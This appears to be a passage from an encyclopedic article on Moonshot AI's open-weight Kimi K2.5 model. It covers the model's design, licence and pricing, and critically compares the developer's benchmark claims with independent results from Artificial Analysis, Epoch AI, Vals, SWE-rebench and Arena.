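# How Kimi K2.5 was tested and received in early 2026

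## The model and what its developer claimed

Kimi K2.5 is a large language model that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released on 27 January 2026. It accepts text, images and video, and anyone may download it. In its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the company called it "the most powerful open-source model to date". The post included scores close to those of the best models then on sale from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and higher on some tests. Over the following weeks, testing firms, programmers and commentators tried the model themselves.

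Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had also worked at Meta and Google, founded Moonshot in early 2023, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI* (2026). Its backers include Alibaba and the investment firm HongShan, according to Mehta's *China’s Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5* (2026). When K2.5 launched, the company was raising money at a valuation of $4.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026) reports that the valuation had reached about $50 billion by October. Moonshot now sells a newer K3 series and, in its *Model Pricing*, announced plans to retire the whole K2 series from its own service by the end of December 2026, though downloaded copies will still work.

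K2.5 built on Kimi K2, a text-only model released in July 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025 (Simon Willison, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, 2025). K2 Thinking wrote out its reasoning before answering and could pause that reasoning to use a tool such as web search. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gave the limit as 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. K2.5 kept these abilities and added vision and Agent Swarm, a mode in which a coordinating agent creates up to 100 subagents that work in parallel.

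### Design and training

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a long word several, and English tokens average three or four characters. For each token, the model runs a long calculation using its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, about 3 per cent, on any one token, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report that Moonshot's researchers posted on 2 February. An ordinary network uses all its parameters on every token, but K2.5 has a mixture-of-experts design. In 60 of its 61 layers, it has 384 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The router sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores, one further expert processes every token, and the layer adds up their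 outputs. The next layer's router then chooses again. The 32 billion figure is the total number of parameters that a single token passes through, and the next token may take a different route. SiliconANGLE's launch-day article wrongly described each expert as a complete network of 32 billion parameters and said that a single expert answers the whole prompt.

The design reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token and the machine has to hold all of them. The download is 595 gigabytes, and Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, expected that running it at home would take something like two $10,000 Mac Studio computers. Most people therefore use the model through Moonshot or another company that hosts it. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, describes the architecture as close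 to K2's, which was a scaled-up version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. K2.5 differs from K2 mainly in its training and the addition of vision.

Moonshot started from a nearly finished copy of K2, which had already learned from 15 trillion tokens of text, and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. A separate vision encoder with 400 million parameters converts images into a form that the language model can process alongside words. For video, the encoder averages frames in groups of four, so a clip four times as long fits into the same space.

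Developers often add images late in training and in large proportions. The Kimi Team tested this practice using a fixed number of training tokens. In one run, images made up 10 per cent of the material from the start. In another, they made up half of the material but were added only after 80 per cent of the training. The run with early images scored higher on all six of the team's measures, with the clearest gain in visual reasoning (43.8 against 39.0) and very small gains in text reasoning and code.

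Moonshot then turned the result into an assistant in two stages. The team first fine-tuned the model on example answers, chosen from candidates that it says came from K2, K2 Thinking and some in-house models it did not name. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Training on visual tasks also raised some text scores by about two points. Nobody outside the company can repeat these experiments, because Moonshot did not publish the code or the data.

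### What Moonshot released, and on what terms

Moonshot describes K2.5 as open source. "Open-weight" is more exact, because anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, but not everything that went into making them. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) records weights for the final model, none for the base model that preceded fine-tuning, and a code repository with no training code. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, in the newsletter The Batch, lists both training data and training methods as undisclosed. This is fair for the data but too harsh for the methods, since the technical report gives the reward formulas and the order of the training stages. The report describes the data only in broad categories, so an outsider cannot look up whether it included a given text or test question.

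Kimi K2.5 is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software, with one added condition that affects very few users. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or brings in more than $20 million a month, must display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in that product. Willison called this licence "janky", and had described the similar terms of K2 Thinking as "not quite open source". When K2 Thinking came out, The Decoder suggested that Moonshot may have set those terms because it worried that American companies would build on cheap Chinese models without telling anyone.

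Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing* lists prices of $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service. Input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request costs $0.10 per million tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a browser or a terminal. The discount matters for agents because they typically resend the growing record of their work at every step. A job with a million input tokens, four fifths of them repeated, and 50,000 output tokens would cost $0.35. The model can take in 262,144 tokens at once. Users choose between an instant mode, which answers directly, and a thinking mode, which reasons at length first. Moonshot's website and app also offer the swarm and an agent mode with tools already set up.

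K2.5 used many tokens in thinking mode, which offset part of the saving from its low price per token. In the Kimi Team's own measurements, it averaged 36,000 tokens per problem on a set of olympiad mathematics questions, compared with 18,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, K2.5 averaged 24,000 tokens and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 13,000.

### The scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The Kimi Team's main table has about fifty rows and compares K2.5 mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, each set to reason at length. These were among the most capable models available at the time, though several generations of successors have since surpassed them. Four rows, all scored in percentages, attracted most of the attention.

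| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 30.1 | 30.8 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard questions, some with images, from specialists in mathematics, physics and many other fields. A model tested without tools has to answer from what it learned in training, while one tested with tools can search the web, open pages and run code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and has to change the code so that it passes tests written for the actual repair. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent uses a command line to finish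 a practical job, such as building software or configuring a server.

K2.5 came first in one of these four rows. SiliconANGLE reported that it had achieved the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam, which is true only with tools. Without them, it came last of the four models. Tools added 20 points to its score and between 8 and 12 to the others'. Either K2.5 was unusually good at searching and calculating, or Moonshot's tool setup suited it unusually well, and the table doesn't show which. Its recall was also weak on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, where it scored 36.9 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1.

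K2.5's coding results were good but not the best. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved three more of the 500 problems than Gemini 3 Pro and about twenty fewer than Claude Opus 4.5. These results may make K2.5 look closer to the best models than it is, because Raschka suspects that the benchmark no longer separates strong models. Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor scored almost the same on it, though users found the successor better, and some of the problems may be impossible to solve. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, K2.5 scored more than eight points below Claude Opus 4.5.

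K2.5's progress is clearer in comparison with Moonshot's own earlier work. TestingCatalog (2025) gave K2 Thinking's reported score on SWE-bench Verified as 71.3, which is 5.5 points below K2.5's. The Kimi Team measured a rise from 23.9 to 31.5 in under three months on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, without tools.

### How Moonshot arrived at them

Moonshot had a commercial interest in these numbers and made most of the decisions behind them. It disclosed many of those decisions in footnotes and an appendix, and some of them worked against K2.5, but other people still have a lot to check.

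An asterisk in the table marks a score that Moonshot measured itself because it found no published one. About half of the three American models' scores have an asterisk, rising to about seven in ten on the image and video tests. K2.5 also looked strongest on those tests, ranking first on 9 of 17 by the Batch's count. GPT-5.2 returned no answer to roughly a tenth of the visual questions, even after three retries, and Moonshot marked these as wrong. The Kimi Team acknowledges that the scores may understate GPT-5.2's true ability.

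GPT-5.2's asterisked score of 8.6 per cent on OSWorld-Verified is hard to believe. The benchmark tests how well a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. K2.5 scored 63.3 per cent, and the same report lists Operator, an older OpenAI system, at 42.9. OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to be so much worse than Operator, so the test setup probably did not suit it.

The rival scores for the four benchmarks in the table above have a different problem. They carry no asterisk, which means Moonshot took them from published results that other people had obtained with other harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory during a task, and it can change a score by more than the gap between two good models. On SWE-bench, Moonshot ran K2.5 in its own harness, which had six simple tools and instructions written for this kind of work. On Humanity's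 Last Exam, Moonshot's harness cleared old search results when the record grew too long, and Moonshot told the model in its instructions that the problem was very difficult and that it must use tools.

BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, shows the size of the effect. K2.5 scored 60.6 when any task that exceeded its memory counted as a failure, and 74.9 when the harness discarded the accumulated history at that point and let the model continue. GPT-5.2's published score was 65.8, so K2.5 was 5.2 points behind under the first method and 9.1 points ahead under the second.

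Moonshot also changed modes between tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the summary that accompanies the download, lists its scores under the heading "Thinking", but the scores for SWE-bench (76.8) and Terminal-Bench (50.8) come from runs with thinking switched off. Moonshot turned it off for Terminal-Bench because its way of managing memory in thinking mode did not work with the benchmark's standard harness, so 50.8 may be too low. For SWE-bench, Moonshot wrote that the highest scores came without thinking, which implies that it tried both modes and published the better result. The thinking mode may therefore score below 76.8.

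Some of the launch claims rested on tests that only Moonshot could run. It reported improvements over K2 Thinking of 59.3 and 24.3 per cent on two private benchmarks of office work, while the description attached to the chart of those results gives 71.2 and 39.0. Anyone can run public benchmarks, but their questions circulate online and can end up in training data. Moonshot blocked the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, during Humanity's Last Exam so that it could not look up the answers. The model may still have seen the questions in its training data, 15 trillion tokens of undisclosed material, so new questions from outsiders are better evidence than another run of the old ones.

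Because K2.5's weights are public, many companies can host it, and they do not all run it equally well. A poor result in an independent test could come from the model or from the company hosting it. Moonshot advised anyone trying to reproduce its results to use its official service, and published a tool for checking the accuracy of other hosts.

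## Scores from independent testing organisations

On launch day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated K2.5 the best open-weight model, just behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later ranked it similarly using a different method. K2.5 did worse on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent programming tasks, where it scored well below models it had nearly matched in Moonshot's table and also below its predecessor.

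### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. Version 4.0, which the firm used from January to June 2026, had ten tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office work), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line jobs), SciCode (scientific programming) |
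| General | AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents), AA-Omniscience (factual recall), IFBench (following instructions) |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), CritPt (unpublished physics problems) |

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions. On Terminal-Bench Hard, every model attempts 44 tasks three times in the same harness, with at most 100 steps per attempt. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model plays a support agent and another language model plays the customer. The attempt succeeds only if the customer's problem is fixed by the end, for example if their mobile data works. Testing every model the same way avoids a weakness of Moonshot's table, where many of the scores for American models came from other people's harnesses. No model's developer chose the shared harness, though it may still suit some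 models better than others.

The firm made version 4.0 harder because the best models had less and less room to improve their scores on the old one. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. One of the ten results is an Elo rating that the firm converts into points, so a total of 47 does not mean that 47 per cent of answers were correct.

K2.5 scored 47 in thinking mode on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Shortly before K2.5's release, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in The Batch, listed GPT-5.2 at 51, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48. The best open-weight model was then GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 42. According to Artificial Analysis' launch-day note, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had models ahead of K2.5.

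The five-point lead over GLM-4.7 is substantial, but the one-point deficit to Gemini 3 Pro means little. The Decoder reported a score of 50 for GPT-5.2 when version 4.0 of the index came out, and that score rose by a point within weeks although the model was the same. This may be because Artificial Analysis revised its office-work ratings during this period after fixing rare failures in the test environment. The index used only English text, so K2.5's ability to read images, its main advance on K2 Thinking, did not contribute to its score of 47.

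### Office work, cost and images

K2.5's best result was on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a presentation or an analysis. The models can run commands and browse the web. For each task, a judge compares the work of two models and picks a winner or declares a tie, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo scores. K2.5 scored 1309, behind only OpenAI and Anthropic models.

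The gap between two Elo scores implies a win rate. On the standard scale, a model that is *d* points ahead should win this share of contests:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Artificial Analysis put K2.5's implied win rate over GLM-4.7 at 66 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean the models were equal. That corresponds to a rating gap of about 115 points (400 × log₁₀(0.66 / 0.34)). The Batch had listed GLM-4.7 at 1185 earlier in the month, which would make the gap 124 points and the win rate 67 per cent. Artificial Analysis's revision of the ratings could account for this small difference.

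The Batch also listed GPT-5.2 at 1428 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 1399. By the same formula, K2.5 would lose to GPT-5.2 about 66 per cent of the time and to Claude Opus 4.5 about 63 per cent. On office work, K2.5 trailed GPT-5.2 by about as much as it led GLM-4.7, a wider gap than the four points between 47 and 51 might suggest.

Gemini 3 Pro judged these contests. Language models can favor work that resembles their own, but K2.5 still finished above Gemini 3 Pro. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a panel of three models and reset the scale so that human experts scored 1000. K2.5's score of 1309 comes from the old scale, so it can't be used to compare K2.5 with a human expert.

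Running the whole index on K2.5 cost $371. The Decoder gives $988 for Gemini 3 Pro, $1,510 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $2,322 for GPT-5.2, so K2.5 came within four points of the leader at about a sixth of the cost. But it was expensive for an open-weight model. DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each cost less than a fifth as much. K2.5's 89 million output tokens, at $3 per million, made up $267 of the bill, and input tokens the rest. These figures exclude the discounts that hosts give for repeated input, which the firm only began to count in June.

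About 82 million of those output tokens were reasoning, compared with 95 million for K2 Thinking and 160 million for GLM-4.7. Artificial Analysis called this moderate in its launch note, where it compared K2.5 with models of similar ability. But on its product page it calls K2.5 "very verbose" beside an average of 15 million for large open-weight models, including those that answer without reasoning first. K2.5 was also slow on Moonshot's own service, at 39 tokens per second against a median of 55 for large open-weight models.

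Artificial Analysis tested vision separately with MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 multiple-choice questions about images. K2.5 scored 75 per cent, compared with the 78.5 per cent Moonshot AI had reported, a difference of about 60 questions. Moonshot averaged three runs and Artificial Analysis normally does one, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large on this many questions, so the prompts or settings probably contributed. Even with the lower score, K2.5 was level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro, which broadly supports Moonshot's claims about vision.

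### Factual recall and hallucination

The launch note also credited K2.5 with a "low hallucination rate" of 64 per cent. A hallucination here is a wrong answer given when the model should have admitted it did not know. The rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model being tested has no tools and is told to answer only if it is confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

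If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the two main scores are:

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets zero for declining to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. The Batch described it as a share of all answers, but that cannot be right, because Gemini 3 Pro got 54 per cent of its answers correct and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent.

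K2.5 scored −11 on the index. Together with the 64 per cent rate, this implies that it answered about 32 per cent of the questions correctly and 43 per cent wrongly. It declined or gave a partial answer on the remaining quarter.

When K2.5 could not answer a question correctly, it made up an answer nearly two times in three. This rate was lower than those of K2 Thinking (74 per cent), GPT-5 (81 per cent) and Gemini 3 Pro (88 per cent), but higher than Claude Opus 4.5's 58 per cent and the 26 per cent that Jackson and colleagues had measured for the small Claude 4.5 Haiku. They had also found a rate of 64 per cent for xAI's Grok 4, which they described as bringing "substantial penalties".

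A model with a lower rate can still make more errors. Gemini 3 Pro was less likely than K2.5 to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it answered many more correctly, so it got about 40 per cent of all the questions wrong, slightly fewer than K2.5. K2.5 was a poor source of facts without a search tool, which fits its weak result on SimpleQA Verified in Moonshot's own table.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

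Artificial Analysis can compare models directly because each one takes the same ten tests. Epoch AI wanted a scale that covers several years of models, most of which never took the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses a statistical model to join many benchmarks together. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b])$$

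Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results.

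Models that took two tests make it possible to compare models that took only one. The first GPT-4, for example, scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 1 per cent on a mock version of AIME, an American competition for strong students, so the fit gives the AIME problems a much higher difficulty. GPT-5 scored about 90 per cent on the same AIME problems but 27 per cent on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

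The documented version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was fitted to 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch produced some of these results itself, but others came from benchmark creators and model developers, so the index is not wholly independent of companies' claims.

The table gives ECI scores from Epoch AI and scores from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. The last column gives Epoch's uncertainty range.

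| Model | Artificial Analysis | ECI | ECI range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 153.8 | 151.2–160.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 149.6 | 146.6–155.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 148.4 | 145.5–154.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 143.8 | 139.6–149.4 |

K2.5 is fourth on both scales. It is almost level with Gemini 3 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index but five points behind it on the ECI, where GPT-5 scores 150 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. K2.5's ECI is 2.3 points higher than K2 Thinking's, which is 146.1. The uncertainty ranges overlap a great deal, and the top of K2.5's is above GPT-5.2's central estimate. This doesn't mean the two models are equal, because some of the uncertainty probably concerns the scale itself and would move all the scores together.

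The two indices give different rankings for GLM-5, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 11 February. Artificial Analysis ranked it above K2.5, but its ECI is 146.5, 1.9 points below K2.5's. Artificial Analysis reserves a quarter of its score for agent tasks, so a model that improves mainly at office work or customer support rises quickly. The ECI has no fixed share for such tasks. It combines whatever results exist for each model, and strong mathematics scores can raise the estimate. Epoch also reduces ability to a single number, although two models may be good at different things. The ranges are too wide for a 1.9-point gap to show which model was better overall.

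FrontierMath is useful here because outsiders cannot easily train on it. According to Our World in Data, 338 of its 350 problems are private. Epoch later corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly the same, so a model's rank was more reliable than its exact score.

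### Independent runs of coding tests

Vals AI (2026), another testing company, ran K2.5 on 17 benchmarks and placed it first among open-weight models on 13 of them. These included SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, the two coding tests that featured most in Moonshot's launch. Vals used Moonshot's service and its recommended temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. K2.5 also did well on Finance Agent, a Vals test where K2 Thinking had not excelled.

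The ranking supports Moonshot's claim to have the best open-weight coding model at launch, but the exact score of 76.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is more doubtful. In April, Vals AI measured only 74.5 per cent for K2.6, the next model in the series. K2.6 is unlikely to be worse at coding than K2.5, as it scored 63.9 per cent on Vals' overall index against K2.5's 59.6. Moonshot's harness, with instructions written for this benchmark, probably produced higher scores than Vals' did. Vals' setup seems to have given lower scores generally, because K2.6's 74.5 per cent was the fourth-best score of any model it had tested.

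Both companies used problems that had been public for years. SWE-rebench collects new ones each month, which makes it much less likely that a model saw the solutions in training. According to AI-Radar, its January 2026 round had 48 tasks from changes programmers had proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub the previous month. The tasks take the same form as SWE-bench tasks.

Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* reproduces some of the SWE-rebench results. K2.5 solved 37.9 per cent of the tasks, the lowest score among the eight models listed. The next table shows these results beside the SWE-bench Verified scores that Moonshot published.

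| Model | SWE-bench Verified, in Moonshot's table | SWE-rebench, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 43.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 37.9 |

K2.5 trailed GPT-5.2 by 14 points, up from about 3, and trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 9 after narrowly leading it before. GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 also scored higher than K2.5, with 41.3 and 42.1 per cent. Prior exposure to the older problems could explain the change, as could the switch away from Moonshot's harness.

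Chance is another possible explanation, because the test has only 48 tasks. K2.5 solved about 18 on average, Claude Opus 4.5 about 21 and GPT-5.2 about 25. Wizwand gives K2.5's score a standard error of 1.2 points, but that is too small to include the variation from which tasks the organisers happened to collect. The usual formula for a percentage gives about 7 points for a sample of this size. The models were all tested on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat firmer than that figure implies, but a gap of two or three tasks is still weak evidence.

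The result for K2 Thinking gives another reason for caution. It solved 43.8 per cent, and SWE-rebench highlighted its first-attempt success rate as the best among open-weight models. But K2.5 beat K2 Thinking on the ECI and, by Moonshot's figures, on SWE-bench Verified, so its lower score on SWE-rebench is more likely due to chance or a problem with how the benchmark was run than to a real decline in programming ability. GPT-5.2's larger lead is harder to dismiss. It resembles an earlier finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested K2 Thinking on software engineering and cybersecurity and found it behind leading American models, including the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

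### Differences between hosts

Artificial Analysis counted 17 companies that offered K2.5, and their versions can differ. K2.5 already comes in a compact four-bit format, but a host may quantize it further, storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. A host may also make errors in the temporary memory that the model uses during a long answer, choose a different temperature, or fail to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it between tool calls.

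Moonshot learned of these problems from users who could not reproduce K2 Thinking's scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the complaints to wrong settings. The company responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 in thinking mode on its own service. It then found that its service and another host scored very differently on a public benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

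Moonshot's first checking program, from 2025, focused on tool calls. An agent may make hundreds of these in one job, so a small fault can ruin the result. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how the program sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's service. It checks whether the model called a tool in the same cases and whether the call had the right format.

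The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot recommended at K2.5's launch and released as open source with K2.6 in April, has six checks. The first confirms that the host enforces the right settings, and a host must pass it before the others begin. OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all. MMMU-Pro then tests more varied images. The AIME 2025 mathematics problems require very long answers, which can expose memory errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. The last two checks cover tool calls and a full run of SWE-bench, though Moonshot did not release the SWE-bench part. The whole process takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, so few ordinary customers will run it.

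The verifier checks whether a host's results match those of Moonshot, which also sells access to the model and benefits when customers distrust its competitors. But some of those competitors' customers had similar complaints. In the Hacker News discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of Glama, which passes requests on to many hosts, said they had removed all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment included no measurements.

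The reliability of the independent scores depends partly on who hosted the model. Vals used Moonshot's service, so a faulty third-party copy cannot explain its results. Epoch AI lists a single ECI score for two versions of K2.5, one of them hosted by the American company Fireworks. Wizwand's entry for SWE-rebench does not name the host, so a faulty copy of the model could explain K2.5's low score there.

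## Blind votes and small specialist tests

The composite indices are based on fixed tests, while Arena, a company formerly called LMArena, asks members of the public which of two answers they prefer. K2.5 ranked between fifth and 25th on Arena from February to April 2026. Programmers and writers also ran small tests on K2.5, some with a single item. In these, it ranged from nearly level with Claude Opus 4.5 to far behind it.

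### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena's website types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, then learns the models' names. Visitors ask whatever they like, so there is no fixed list of questions that a model could have seen in training.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry statistical model to the votes. This gives every AI model a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The formula is the same as for the Elo scores above, so a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of the time. Arena uses the scores that best match all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired but faced some of the same opponents.

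The margin of error on a score shrinks as the number of votes grows. If a model faces equally good opponents and there are no ties, its win rate after *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which converts to about 347/√n points. The 95 per cent margin is roughly twice that, or ±22 points after 1,000 votes and ±7 after 10,000.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company removes votes where an answer gave away the model's identity, and votes from people who seem to choose at random. If Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. K2.5 joined the Text ranking on 27 January, the day of its release, so Arena had probably already been collecting votes on it under a hidden name.

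A vote shows which answer a person liked better after a quick look. Votes are a reasonable way to judge whether an explanation is clear or a web page looks right. They work less well when an answer contains factual errors that the voter doesn't notice, or for long agent jobs. In *DAYJOB*, the data company Surge AI complains that some leaderboards "reward the answers that convince you in two seconds". Surge AI has an interest in making this criticism because it promotes a rival leaderboard graded by doctors, lawyers and engineers.

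Arena's own rankings give some support to the complaint. In the Text ranking of 8 April, which the bank MUFG reproduced in *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), K2.5 was 25th, a version of the much older GPT-4o was 38th, and GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, was 40th. GPT-5.2 had beaten K2.5 on both composite indices, so the voters were evidently rewarding something that those indices do not measure, such as tone or layout.

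### Where K2.5 placed

Arena runs separate rankings for different kinds of request. The table follows K2.5 in thinking mode, which Arena ranks separately from instant mode.

| Date (2026) | Ranking | Score | Place overall | Place among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Code | 1447 | 5th | 1st |
| March | Code | 1431 | 14th | 3rd |
| March | Vision | 1246 | 10th | 1st |
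| March | Text | 1453 | 22nd | 2nd |
| 8 April | Text | not given | 25th | 3rd |

The March figures come from a copy of Arena's data in CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* (2026). The first row is the least certain, because it comes from an undated article by Saad Ullah on the news site Aigazine. Arena added K2.5 to the Code ranking on 2 February and GLM-5 on 12 February. Ullah says K2.5 had passed GLM-4.7 but does not mention GLM-5, so the ranking in the article probably dates from between those two additions.

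At the time, Code Arena tested web development by having models build pages and small applications. This is a narrower skill than the name suggests, and one that Moonshot had emphasised at launch. Another Aigazine article reported that K2.5 ranked first overall on DesignArena, a different ranking board, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither result shows how well K2.5 repairs a large existing program, which is what SWE-bench tests.

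K2.5's rank is a poor guide to how far it trailed the leading model. In March it was 10th in Vision and 22nd in Text, but it trailed the leader by similar margins of 44 and 49 points. Against the leader, it would have won about 44 per cent of votes in Vision and 43 per cent in Text. K2.5 ranked lower in Text because more models there had similar scores. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was four places below K2.5 in Text but only one point behind.

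K2.5 ranked higher in Code than in Text, but it was many more points behind the top model. It trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 117 points, which implies that it would win about 34 per cent of votes between the two. CodeSOTA makes such gaps look small by expressing them as percentages, describing GLM-5 as "just 7% behind" Claude Opus 4.6 in Code. Percentages mean little on this scale because its zero point is arbitrary. GLM-5's 103-point deficit implies that it would lose almost two in three votes against Claude Opus 4.6.

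New models account for most of K2.5's low place in Text. Of the 24 entries above it on 8 April, at least 15 had joined after K2.5, according to Arena's log. Among the models already listed on 27 January, K2.5 would have been ninth or tenth. Some of the newcomers were versions of the same model, with Claude Opus 4.6 taking two places and Grok 4.20 taking three.

New arrivals don't fully explain K2.5's fall in the Code ranking. Its score dropped by 16 points, and GLM-4.7, on the list since December, went from below it to eight points above it. The early score probably came from few votes, and a change of 16 points is within the margin of error for a model with about 1,000 votes. K2.5's initial fifth place may therefore have been partly luck, and it was too uncertain to treat as settled.

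K2.5 benefited from having fewer competitors in the Vision ranking, which did not include Claude Opus 4.6 until 31 March. K2.6 joined on 22 April and placed 15th, 14 points above K2.5, according to a post by LMArena. K2.5 had so fallen at least six places since March, though it was still second among open-weight models. A 14-point lead means K2.6 would beat K2.5 about 52 per cent of the time.

Instant mode scored 1240 points on images in March, nearly as many as thinking mode's 1246. On coding questions in the Text ranking, Arena (2026) gave instant mode 1506 points on 14 May. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1563 but cost $20 per million tokens, compared with $1.52 for K2.5. No cheaper model scored higher than K2.5, even though K2.5 was by then more than three months old.

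### WeirdML

In his February review, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected results from several small tests and judged the model "pretty good". The least favorable result came from WeirdML, Håvard Tveit Ihle's benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets.

In one task, the program receives the coordinates of 512 points. Some of them trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The program has to learn to name the shape from labelled examples. In the harder version, the shapes also vary in position, angle and size, so learning where the points of a star usually fall doesn't help. Other tasks are to put nine shuffled pieces of an image back in order and to use the list of moves from a chess game between beginners to predict the winner.

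The language model writes the program, and Ihle's system runs it on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, stopping it after two minutes. The model then receives the program's output and its accuracy on the test data, and can submit an improved version. It gets five submissions, and the best one counts. Ihle normally repeats each task five times and averages the results over 17 tasks. He has published details of only six, so models cannot have been trained on online descriptions of the others.

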